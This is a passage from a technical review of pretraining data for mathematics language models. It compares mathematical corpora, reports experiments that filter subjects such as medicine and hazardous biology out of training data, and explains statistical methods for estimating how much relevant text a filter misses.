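It is harder to tell whether DeepSeekMath's advantage over Proof-Pile-2 comes from size or quality. The DeepSeekMath researchers compared models trained on each corpus after 50 billion tokens, about one pass over Proof-Pile-2, and the model trained on their corpus was already ahead. They conclude that their text is better on average. But they sampled Proof-Pile-2's web text, papers and code in the ratio 4:2:1, so by then one model had trained on the web text about twice, while the other had not repeated any DeepSeekMath text.

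OpenWebMath had the opposite effect on Mistral, lowering its GSM8K and MATH scores. Mistral started from 47% on GSM8K, had probably seen plenty of similar web text and received only 0.59 billion tokens, whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter model started from almost nothing. Whether a corpus helps depends on what the model already knows, so a ranking of corpora from one model may not hold for another.

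### Problems in Chinese

The CMATH column shows the effect of language mixed with other differences between the corpora. DeepSeekMath contains a lot of Chinese, and the model trained on it solved 41.5% of the Chinese problems, 24.7 points more than the 16.8% solved by the model trained on OpenWebMath. Its lead on the English word problems of GSM8K was about half as large, at 12.3 points.

Training on OpenWebMath, which is entirely in English, raised the score on CMATH, a set of Chinese word problems, by 4.5 points, so some of what the model learned about word problems carried over to another language. Training on MathPile, which is also in English, lowered the CMATH score to 1.2%. The difference between the two results must come mainly from something other than language, such as the research papers or the number of passes.

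Shao and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The model's score fell from 17.9% to 2.8% after training on MathPile and rose to 23.6% after training on DeepSeekMath. The questions have four options, so 23.6% is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Changes in the score are therefore more likely to reflect whether the model finishes with a valid option than whether it can do the mathematics.

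### Why research papers did not help

Because MathPile's poor result was surprising, the DeepSeek team tested arXiv text more directly. They added a second corpus, ArXiv-RedPajama, which contains 28 billion tokens of LaTeX source from all arXiv papers, with preambles, comments, macros and bibliographies removed. They also trained a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, for 40 billion tokens on each corpus. The last column gives results on miniF2F, a collection of Olympiad-style problems stated in formal logic. The model reads a problem and an ordinary proof, then writes a formal proof sketch that a program called Sledgehammer tries to complete.

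| Text | GSM8K, 1.3B model | MATH, 1.3B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH, 7B model | miniF2F, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.0% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% |
| MathPile | 2.7% | 3.3% | 23.6% | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| ArXiv-RedPajama | 3.3% | 3.4% | 28.1% | 11.1% | 11.9% |

Two separate teams prepared the arXiv papers differently, and neither version helped on these tests. The larger version nearly halved the number of miniF2F problems solved. This is the most informative result, because one might expect research papers to teach formal proof even if they don't teach arithmetic.

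The researchers list three limits to the finding. They did not test tasks close to the papers themselves, such as turning a formal proof into ordinary prose, and they did not mix the papers with other text. Larger models might also benefit where the ones they tested did not.

DeepSeekMath's results hint that adding arXiv papers to web text may help. Its model trained on Proof-Pile-2, which draws two-sevenths of its tokens from arXiv, did slightly better than the one trained on OpenWebMath alone. The code in Proof-Pile-2, or fewer repetitions of the web pages, could equally explain the difference. The training mixture for the final 7B model still included 10% arXiv text.

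In a larger experiment, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Data Darwinism Part I*) tested the mixture directly. They first trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from scratch on web pages, code and mathematical web text, leaving out scientific books and papers. A weak result therefore could not be explained by the models having already learned from the papers in earlier training. They then continued pretraining for 600 billion tokens, on either the original mixture or one that was half scientific text.

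Filtered but otherwise unaltered books and papers gave negligible gains, even on an exam that a language model had written from similar documents. Having a language model remove reference lists and repair broken formulas raised the average over more than twenty tests by 0.38 points. Having one also spell out skipped steps and explain terms in the papers brought the total gain to 1.36 points. The 3B model scored 2.12 points higher with the finished corpus than with the original mixture, and the 7B model scored 2.95 points higher. Shao and colleagues had thought a larger model might gain more.

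The corpus covers medicine, engineering and social science as well as mathematics, and most of it came from scanned pages, so these figures don't measure the value of LaTeX papers in mathematics. They agree with the previous section's result that a model learned more from rewritten arXiv papers than from the originals. In both experiments the subject matter stayed the same and the form changed, which suggests that papers fail to help mainly because they skip steps a learner needs.

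None of these tests includes research-level problems. A model trained on papers might follow a new paper's argument better than one trained on homework forums, but GSM8K and MATH scores would not show this. The evidence supports only the claim that unaltered arXiv papers do little to help with school and competition problems.

### Filtered text against twenty times as much general text

Paster and colleagues asked how much general text it would take to match a filtered corpus. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 14.7 billion tokens of OpenWebMath and compared it with Pythia, an existing model of the same design trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile.

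| Training text | Easy algebra | Easy algebra, most common of 16 answers | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath, 14.7 billion tokens | 5.62% | 9.55% | 16.67% |
| Half OpenWebMath, half ProofPile, 14.7 billion tokens | 5.06% | 10.11% | 13.22% |
| The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 3.93% | 5.62% | 21.80% |

The model trained on OpenWebMath, the filtered corpus, scored higher on algebra than a model trained on 20 times as many tokens. The algebra scores are all multiples of 1/178, which suggests a test of 178 questions. If so, the OpenWebMath model answered 10 questions correctly against the other model's 7, or 17 against 10 when each model's answer was the most common of 16 attempts. The sample is small, but the OpenWebMath model also had lower perplexity in all seven subject areas of MATH.

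Pythia, which was trained on the general text of The Pile, did better on arithmetic than the model trained on OpenWebMath. This may be because OpenWebMath contains too little simple arithmetic, but it may also be because Pythia was better at writing programs. Paster and colleagues chose this test, part of a collection called LILA, to measure coding ability, and The Pile includes a large collection of code from GitHub. On GSM8K, which involves no programming, the OpenWebMath model had a slightly lower (better) perplexity, at 1.91 against 1.94.

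### Better extraction or more pages

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues came closer to isolating the quality of the text in their comparison for Nemotron-CC-Math. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had trained on 9 trillion tokens. In each run, one mathematics corpus made up 30% of the training mixture, and the other sources stayed in fixed proportions. They compared the smaller, stricter versions of each corpus in runs of 100 billion tokens and the larger versions in runs of 300 billion. HumanEval+ tests whether a model can write short Python programs.

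| Mathematics corpus | Tokens in the run (billions) | Passes over the corpus | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 100 | 2.0 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 32.5 |
| MegaMath, refined pages | 100 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 73.5 | 31.0 |
| FineMath, score 4 or more | 100 | 3.1 | 35.8 | 76.0 | 32.2 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math, score 4 or more | 100 | 0.6 | 40.6 | 76.3 | 34.8 |
| OpenWebMath | 300 | 6.1 | 34.2 | 76.4 | 33.5 |
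| MegaMath, all web pages | 300 | 0.3 | 31.6 | 78.2 | 32.3 |
| FineMath, score 3 or more | 300 | 2.6 | 34.6 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math, score 3 or more | 300 | 0.7 | 44.2 | 80.1 | 37.2 |

The headline gains on MATH range from 4.8 points, over FineMath in the short training run, to 12.6 points, over MegaMath in the long one. All the MATH scores are multiples of 0.2, so the team seems to have used a 500-problem subset. On 500 problems, a 4.8-point lead is 24 problems, which could be due to chance. The 9.6-point lead over FineMath in the long training run is too large to be due to chance.

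Corpus size can't explain all of the gains. In the longer training run, MegaMath was twice as large as Nemotron-CC-Math but did worst on MATH. OpenWebMath, which the model trained on six times, nearly matched FineMath. Nemotron-CC-Math does have an advantage over these two smaller corpora, because none of its text was repeated in either run.

On GSM8K, the lead over FineMath was 0.3 points in the short run and 0.6 in the long one, too small to be meaningful. Better extraction improved scores on the formula-heavy test but barely changed them on word problems. This fits the earlier MegaMath experiment, in which recovering formulas added little to scores that came mostly from word problems.

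The team reused the other corpora's page lists, so its selection was similar. But it kept more pages and applied FineMath's classifier after cleaning the text, so extraction is not the only difference between the corpora. Testing extraction alone would require training on the same pages in each team's version, but the researchers found only 97,788 pages common to all the corpora they checked, which they considered far too few for a training run.

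Results on code also improved, although the team was not looking for this. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the improvement to program snippets that other extractors had damaged or dropped. By their count, about 4.3 million of the larger corpus's 101 million documents contain snippets. A language model graded how well each corpus preserved code, giving theirs 3.00 out of 3, OpenWebMath and FineMath 2.50 each, and MegaMath 1.75.

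The explanation is plausible, but the results don't follow it closely. In the short training run, MegaMath's model had the worst-preserved code but the best score on MBPP+, another programming test, at 46.0 against 45.1. The largest reported gain, 14.3 points over FineMath on MBPP+, also looks odd. FineMath's model scored only 29.2 there but had the best score of the four, 57.6, on MBPP, which has the same problems with fewer checks. Nobody has trained a model on Nemotron-CC-Math with the snippets removed, which would settle whether the explanation is right.

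### Easy problems and hard problems

Several of these experiments raised scores on either GSM8K or MATH and lowered them on the other. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) produced the same split on purpose. They trained models from scratch on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and replaced part of the mathematics with more strictly structured mathematics, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same.

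To find the structured text, they trained a fastText classifier to tell computer code from other text, using 200,000 samples of each, then ran it over the mathematics as a domain filter. It picked out documents laid out like code, with indented steps. These were about five times as long as typical documents and averaged 4.4 derivation steps instead of 3.4.

| Test | Change with more structured text |
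|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | +47.78% |
| CollegeMath | +30.05% |
| MATH | +23.17% |
| CMath (school problems) | −2.00% |
| GSM8K | −6.29% |

These seem to be relative changes, so a large percentage gain on a hard test may mean few extra problems solved, but the direction is clear. The researchers suggest that step-by-step structure hinders a model on problems it could solve directly in ordinary language. Length and layout changed together with the reasoning steps, and the classifier had learned only to recognise code, so the experiment doesn't show whether length, layout or reasoning steps helped.

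Question-and-answer text has an even stronger effect on hard problems. In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. After 6 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science, it solved 22.0% of MATH problems. Questions with answers made up half of the last 2 trillion tokens, after which it solved 62.8%. Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 39.6% on MATH but did better than the smaller model on GSM8K, with 76.8% against 72.9%.

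Some of that jump comes from practice on similar problems. The largest set of mathematical questions in the mixture came from a method that starts from existing benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH and has a strong model write many solutions. The daVinci-LLM team reports that synthetic questions helped on tasks like their sources but little in other fields. The model's general knowledge scores held up, so a corpus that was 70% questions in its final stage did not cause the collapse that AMPS and DM-Mathematics had caused in Mistral. The daVinci-LLM questions were varied and came after 6 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

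Rewriting web text also helped with hard problems. With equal volumes of data, daVinci-LLM scored 7 points higher on MATH when trained on pages that a language model had cleaned and reorganised than on pages that the team had only filtered.

### Effects outside mathematics

Training on mathematical text can improve a model's other abilities. After training on 150 billion tokens of DeepSeekMath text, Shao and colleagues' small model rose from 24.5% to 32.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 28.1% to 32.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. MMLU has many questions on mathematics and science, so part of that gain is in subjects close to the training text.

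Training on mathematics made the model worse at programming. After 400 billion tokens of code, it solved 25.0% of the HumanEval programming tasks, but after further training on mathematics it solved only 12.2%. A model trained on code and mathematics together solved 29.3%, but it scored 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 20.5% for a model trained on mathematics alone. A small model may lack the capacity to learn both well.

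Zhao and colleagues measured the trade-off differently, by replacing the mathematics in their corpus with text from the other domains. Models that kept the mathematics scored 37% higher on competition programming problems from Codeforces but 17% lower on CruxEval, which asks what a given program will output. The team also removed stand-alone program code, and models that kept the code scored about 23% lower on MATH and about the same on GSM8K. This seems to contradict Shao and colleagues, who found that training on code before mathematics helps. But their code came in an earlier stage and took no tokens away from the mathematics.

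A broad average can also hide weakness in a single topic. In an informal trial, DeepSeek's 7B model, then the strongest open base model of its size on these tests, could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses. Shao and colleagues suggest that the selection of training data may be responsible, but they did not test this by adding geometry pages and retraining. One of the classifiers behind InfiMM-WebMath also missed many geometry problems. The filter may not be the only cause, because geometry depends heavily on diagrams, which a text corpus leaves out.

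## What a model loses when a filter removes a subject

Retraining DeepSeek's model with more geometry pages would show whether the filter caused its weakness in geometry. In removal experiments, researchers do the reverse. They train two models of the same design for the same length of time, but remove everything a domain filter flags from one model's training data. If the models differ, the flagged text is the likely reason. Any ability the two models share can be learned from the remaining text.

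This is a cleaner test than comparing whole corpora, but other text usually has to replace what the filter removes. The filter also drops pages it flagged by mistake, so part of any loss may come from removing pages on other subjects.

### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They removed medicine from the training data because even small models learn enough of it for a loss to be measurable, and they wanted to keep biology, a neighbouring subject. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and disease, but not mental health, public health, pregnancy or childcare, so the filtered data still contained a good deal about human health.

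The filters in the earlier sections keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried filtering single tokens, because medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The other 40% contained a little medical text, like a page about a hydroponic farm that mentions food poisoning in one sentence. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

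The token filter is a classifier that labels each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers used these labels in two ways. In the first, the model still read a flagged token but was not trained to predict it. In the second, they also replaced the token with a placeholder, so the model never read it.

A comparison of token filters and document filters used models of 521 million parameters, trained with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed. When the two kinds of filter made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, the token filter did less harm to their prediction of biology text.

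The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They showed no noticeable drop in other sciences or the humanities, except that the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. The token-filtered models also scored ten to twenty times lower than the unfiltered model for correctness on common health questions. They still used medical words, but seldom properly, and one answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to these answers.

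The filtered models retained some knowledge of the subject. A simple classifier using their internal activations could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's activations. In the smallest models, however, token filtering made it much harder to separate neurology from infectious disease.

### How large the effect is

The paper's best-known figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown, which says how much of the training compute was wasted as far as medicine is concerned. The researchers plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against training compute, and found the point on that curve where the loss equals the filtered model's. Then

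slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the compute spent on the filtered model and C_unfiltered is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. After document filtering, it matches an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

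The larger figure, 7,000, is less certain. It seems to rest on extending the curve beyond the trained models, since the smallest, with 61 million parameters, used roughly 900 times less compute than the largest. It also doesn't measure the compute needed to teach medicine to the finished model, which is far lower.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models, because the filtered models improved more slowly on medical text as compute increased. The researchers warn that the trend could reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. GPT-2, an early example, picked up some basic French from English training documents that sometimes quoted a sentence of French.

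### Where to set the threshold

For their main results, Rathi and Radford set the classifier's threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They also examined how classifier errors and different thresholds affect the results.

Researchers randomly flipped some labels from a classifier used to filter out medical tokens. A small rise in its error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases did progressively less additional harm. They also compared classifiers of different quality, each set to flag 20% of tokens. The more accurate ones removed more of the model's medical ability for the same loss of performance on other text.

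A lower, stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the medical text and, by mistake, 40% of everything else. Only 1% of the medical text is left, but a large model can still learn the other subjects from the remaining 60%. In the experiments, which went up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters brought models closer to losing medicine while keeping the rest, but also made every model somewhat worse at everything.

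Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training, so medical text from early in training had a lasting effect.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are larger, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology with either their blocklist alone or the blocklist and classifier. They repeated some of the remaining text in the filtered training data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

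The test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers deleted 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. A second version of the test presents each option separately, and the researchers check which one the model gives the highest probability.

| Filter on the main corpus | Filter on the final corpus | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
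|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. When the options were shown, they lost 42–50% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The remaining margin may come from general biology or from shortcuts left after the clean-up. Differences of a point or two between the filters could be due to chance.

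General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain from adding the classifier comes mostly from LAMBADA, a passage-completion test on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and one filtered model scored 54.1%. The paper reports 51.9% for the unfiltered model in another table, so the LAMBADA scores are too unstable to support a claim that filtering helped.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models had forgotten how to answer multiple-choice questions, as some of the mathematics models seem to have done. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

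The filtered models also did well on biology questions when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. They had lost stored facts but could still read a technical passage and draw an answer from it.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about weapons of mass destruction in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Part of the remaining lead may not reflect knowledge, because the questions came from the same benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues found easy to game.

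At the threshold they chose, the researchers measured no significant drop in performance on prose, code, general knowledge, chemistry and biology, or mathematics. Stricter thresholds mainly risked lowering performance on chemistry and biology. The mathematics results rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which looks like noise.

The study also shows that a classifier's test score can mislead. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model following written instructions had an F1 score of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model had 0.94. Only the small model needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus. Adding the large model as a second step should have made the filter more accurate, but the language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The team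 suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

### What missed documents still teach

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu. They mainly study a method that goes beyond filtering by periodically training the model to predict medical text badly, but they compare it with ordinary document filtering. Their filter, a form of similarity selection, averages the embeddings of a document's parts and scores the result with a simple classifier trained on labelled pages.

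The threshold that maximised F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring 20% of the text. This removed 99% of medical documents, but with a precision of 0.45, meaning more than half of what they removed was not medical.

Raising a filter's recall from 85% to 99% cuts the text it misses by a factor of 15. If 45% of the removed text was medical, medicine made up about 9% of the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with about a billion parameters, trained on some 20 billion tokens. At 85% recall, roughly 280 million of those would have been medical, more than three times the amount of astronomy text AstroLLaMA trained on. At 99%, about 19 million would have been. Glarou and Jaggi cite a 2025 study by Shilov and colleagues, in which a model's loss on the removed subject dropped quickly once even a few documents on it got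 through.

The next table shows how much filtering at 99% recall raised the loss per token of the correct answer, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Medical questions | Biology questions | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

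A rise of 1.27 in loss means the probability the model gives each token of the right answer falls by a factor of about 3.6 on average. The factor is about 1.6 for biology at the same model size, and close to 1 for other subjects. Loss on biology rises partly because biology overlaps with medicine and partly because a filter with a precision of 0.45 discards some biology text.

The rise in loss on medical questions does not grow with model size, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale. These findings are compatible because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as models get larger, so a constant gap in loss corresponds to a growing slowdown.

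Their results are less favourable to token filtering, however. At a billion parameters, hiding 20% of tokens raised the loss by 3.04 on medical questions and by 1.01 on biology questions, a ratio of 3 to 1, which is practically the same as for document filtering. Unlike Rathi and Radford's experiment, this one did not match the two filters on medical loss, so it does not refute their result, but the advantage of token filtering may depend on how one measures biology.

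Perplexity was again a poor guide to knowledge. On held-out medical papers, the billion-parameter filtered model's loss was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, which makes its perplexity about 23% higher. A model can apparently learn most of what it needs to predict the wording of a medical paper from general scientific writing. The 521-million-parameter filtered model caught up on this measure after training on about 120,000 tokens of medical papers, or about three updates. It had adapted to the style of the papers without learning the medicine, as its loss on medical questions had not improved, going from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's to 1.54 above.

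The team trained each model from scratch only once, and the classifier that filtered the corpus also sorted the web pages used to test general text. The papers and exam questions came from other sources, so that overlap does not affect them.

### What this means for a corpus built by keeping a subject

Across these experiments, factual knowledge of a field depended heavily on documents about that field. Models trained without those documents kept their reading ability, commonsense reasoning and knowledge of distant subjects, because they could also learn these from other text, but they lost some knowledge of neighbouring fields. A developer who builds a medical or astronomy corpus can therefore expect the model to lack facts about any topic the filter leaves out, even if it reads and writes fluently about that topic.

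O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. A general tendency, such as a rude tone, doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text. They use this difference to explain why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had worked less well.

Solving mathematics problems requires both facts and practised steps. Some of that practice may come from code, since Shao and colleagues' models benefited from training on code before mathematics. A filter that rejects every page of code could therefore weaken a mathematics model trained from scratch, although Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that code can also crowd out more useful text.

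The results on missed documents are more encouraging for developers who use a filter to keep a subject. If 15% of medical pages can teach a model a good deal of medicine, a filter that finds only 15% of them could do the same, provided that the pages it keeps are typical of the rest. The pages a LaTeX filter keeps are not typical, and its effect on worksheets written in plain words may be closer to that of a filter that removes 99% of them.

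Removal filters are only a partial analogy for filters that select a subject. They leave most of the corpus in place, 80% or more in the main experiments here, and the general abilities that survived could come from that remaining text. A filter that keeps mathematics discards more than 99% of the web. A model trained from scratch on the result has no such general text to learn from, while continued pretraining starts from a model already trained on it. The removal studies also mainly tested recall of facts, in models far smaller than today's leading ones.

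These studies removed whole subjects, while a keep filter usually drops certain levels or genres within a subject. To test the effect of this partial loss, researchers could remove only the mathematics written without markup from a general corpus and keep the LaTeX pages. Comparing a model trained on that corpus with one trained on the full corpus, using school word problems, would show how much of that skill a model can learn from formula-heavy text alone.

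## Measuring and recovering what a filter discards

A developer needs to know what the filter rejected before running that experiment or repairing a corpus that lacks plainly written mathematics. Precision is easy to measure by labelling a few hundred pages from the finished corpus. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the rejected pages, which can outnumber the kept ones a hundred to one and contain almost nothing on the subject.

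Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence. They call the share of rejected documents that are relevant "elusion" (*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, 2021). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that labelling only the kept documents can never put a useful limit on the number missed. Two collections could have identical kept documents, while every rejected document is off topic in one and relevant in the other. Labelling only the kept documents would give the same results for both.

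### Labelling a sample of rejected pages

The most direct method is to count the kept and rejected pages, label a random sample of each, and combine the results. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the formula:

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of kept and rejected pages, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of relevant pages in the two samples.

When the subject is rare, p₀ is tiny and a small sample of the rejected pages will usually contain no relevant ones. In the earlier example of a million pages, the filter missed 1,000 mathematical pages, or about one in 981 of those it rejected. A developer who labels 200 rejected pages has an 82% chance of finding none of them, and the formula then gives a recall of 100%. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own work an incentive to use small samples. The estimate can also be too high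 on average. In Webber's example, 100 labels from each side gave an average estimate of 31% when the true recall was 25%.

It is safer to calculate how many relevant pages the sample could have missed. If none of n labelled rejects is relevant, then with 95% confidence the elusion, the share of rejects that are relevant, is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 299 labels, that limit is 1%. But if 1% of the collection is mathematical, a filter that dropped pages at random would also leave 1% mathematics among its rejects, so this result is only weak evidence that the filter works better than chance. The next table shows how many labels a developer needs at that base rate, assuming about a million rejected pages.

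| Recall to demonstrate | Mathematical pages the filter may miss | Rejects to label, if none is mathematical |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 598 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,497 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 95% | 500 | 5,990 |

These numbers are minimums, because even a good filter will usually leave a few relevant pages in the sample. If a filter's true recall is 95%, showing that its recall is at least 90% takes about 12,000 labels.

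Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a developer who studies the missed pages and then changes the filter needs fresh labels to measure the new version. A language model can label thousands of pages, but if it wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant pages as mathematical, a sample of 3,000 with three mathematical pages will also produce about 30 false finds. A person should therefore reread every page the model marks as mathematical.

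Stratified sampling reduces the labelling needed to find missed pages by sampling more heavily from the rejects where misses are likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tests it on a keyword filter for online comments. Suppose a second classifier picks out 20,000 borderline pages among the rejects, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 missed pages. Labelling 1,000 of them would turn up about 40 mathematical pages, while a random sample of 1,000 from all the rejects would contain about one. Finding no missed pages in a random sample of 1,000 from the other 961,100 rejects would still leave room for about 2,900, including any genre that neither classifier recognises.

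Checking rejected documents also misses any that the developers never collected. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research papers, had a second reader check 122 of the 591 records excluded at screening, and seven were eligible. The survey estimates that about 21 more remained among the exclusions the second reader did not check, which gives a recall of 98.6%, but it notes that this figure does not cover papers its searches never returned.

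### Searching for useful pages

Yandex used a search engine to look for gaps in its collection as well as in its filters. The audit in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* had four steps:

1. Compare a small model that can search the web with a larger one that cannot, using short factual questions. The small model did much better, and the pages it found supported its answers, so the information was available online.
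2. Retrieve useful pages for the questions.
3. Add those pages to a training run and check that factual scores rise, which they did.
4. Look up each page in the raw collection and in the final corpus.

Of the top five useful pages, 35% had survived selection, Yandex's filters had discarded 24%, and 41% were missing from the raw collection. Sampling the rejected pages could have revealed only the 24%. Yandex used the retrieved pages only for this diagnosis, because adding them would have fitted the corpus to the benchmark.

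A fact on a missing page may still appear on another page. Search engines also favour popular pages, so coverage of obscure ones may be lower than the audit suggests. An audit can only find gaps that its questions test for, so one built from competition problems would reveal little about missing primary-school worksheets.

Yandex found another kind of gap by sorting its legal test questions and documents by area of law. Its web text leaned towards criminal and international law, while users more often asked practical questions, including ones about administrative law. When given an article number, the base model correctly reproduced the text of the Russian statute in only 6% of cases. Comparing questions with documents in this way requires only a topic label for each, so the developer of a mathematics model could do the same with school years or types of problem.

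### Adding rejected text back

A label shows whether a rejected page is on the subject, but not whether a model would learn anything from it. To test this, a developer can score the rejected pages with a stronger classifier, add the highest-scoring ones to the training data, and retrain. Comparing the result with a model trained on the same number of tokens without those pages measures their effect.

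Yandex compared classifiers with half a billion and eight billion parameters, both trained on several hundred thousand documents labelled by a large language model. The text that raised benchmark scores was among the documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8. For mathematics, Yandex dropped an even smaller classifier, with 180 million parameters, because it discarded too many useful documents, although it was precise.

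More text on a subject does not always help. Yandex used a broad classifier for science, technology, engineering and mathematics to select several trillion tokens, which raised scores on engineering tests but lowered them elsewhere. The team concluded that much of this text was irrelevant and used further filters to cut it to several hundred billion tokens. The smaller corpus, combined with rewritten versions of the documents, improved science and engineering scores in small-scale experiments.

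Short retraining runs can also mislead. Factual text that had helped in a short run of continued pretraining did not give the expected gains in a much longer run on a larger corpus. Yandex attributes this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the larger mixture. More passes over the data did not solve the problem, but adding rewritten versions of the factual pages helped.

### Why recall multiplies across stages

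A page reaches the training corpus only if it passes every stage, so the pipeline's recall is the product of the recall at each stage, measured on the relevant pages that reach that stage. If five stages each keep 90% of the relevant pages they receive, the pipeline keeps 59% overall.

In Yandex's audit, the raw collection held 59% of the useful pages, and the selection kept 59% of those, so final coverage was 35%. A perfect filter would therefore have raised coverage only to 59%. Yandex doubled its raw collection and built a new filtering cascade. If the new cascade had run on the old collection and kept 95% of the useful pages in it, coverage would have been 56%.

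Because the cascade sends only about 5% of the corpus to the largest classifier, that step should take roughly 10,000 GPU-hours instead of more than 200,000. The earlier stages favour recall because an irrelevant page that gets through only wastes some compute, while a relevant page they discard cannot be recovered later. If Yandex used the large classifier's output to decide which documents were relevant, the cascade's reported recall of 95% leaves out relevant pages that this classifier scores too low.

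The combined recall of several filters depends on how much their mistakes overlap, so developers can't always find it by multiplying the recall of each filter. Two filters with 80% recall each will together keep 80% of the relevant pages if they miss the same ones, 64% if their mistakes are independent, and 60% if they never miss the same page. A markup rule and a language detector come close to the worst case, because they reject opposite kinds of page.

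### What the repairs cost

The simplest way to recover discarded pages is to loosen an early threshold. Suppose a filter passes 20,000 of a million pages, including 9,000 of the 10,000 mathematical ones, and a looser threshold passes 100,000, including 9,700 mathematical ones. The next classifier must then process 80,000 more pages to gain 700 mathematical ones, or about 114 for each. This is practical if that classifier is small, but each further gain in recall usually requires processing more pages than the last.

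Another repair is to combine the results of several filters, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did when they merged the page lists of four earlier corpora for Nemotron-CC-Math. A union misses only the pages that every filter misses. If the filters make unrelated mistakes,

recall of the union = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

where r₁ to r₄ are the recalls of the four filters. Suppose that 60% of mathematical pages are full of formulas and 40% are plain, and that each filter finds 70% of the first kind and 10% of the second. One filter has a recall of 46%. The union finds 99% of the formula pages and 34% of the plain ones, for an overall recall of 73%. Plain pages rise from 9% of the mathematics found to 19%, still less than half of their natural share. The real gain was probably smaller, because the four corpora are not independent.

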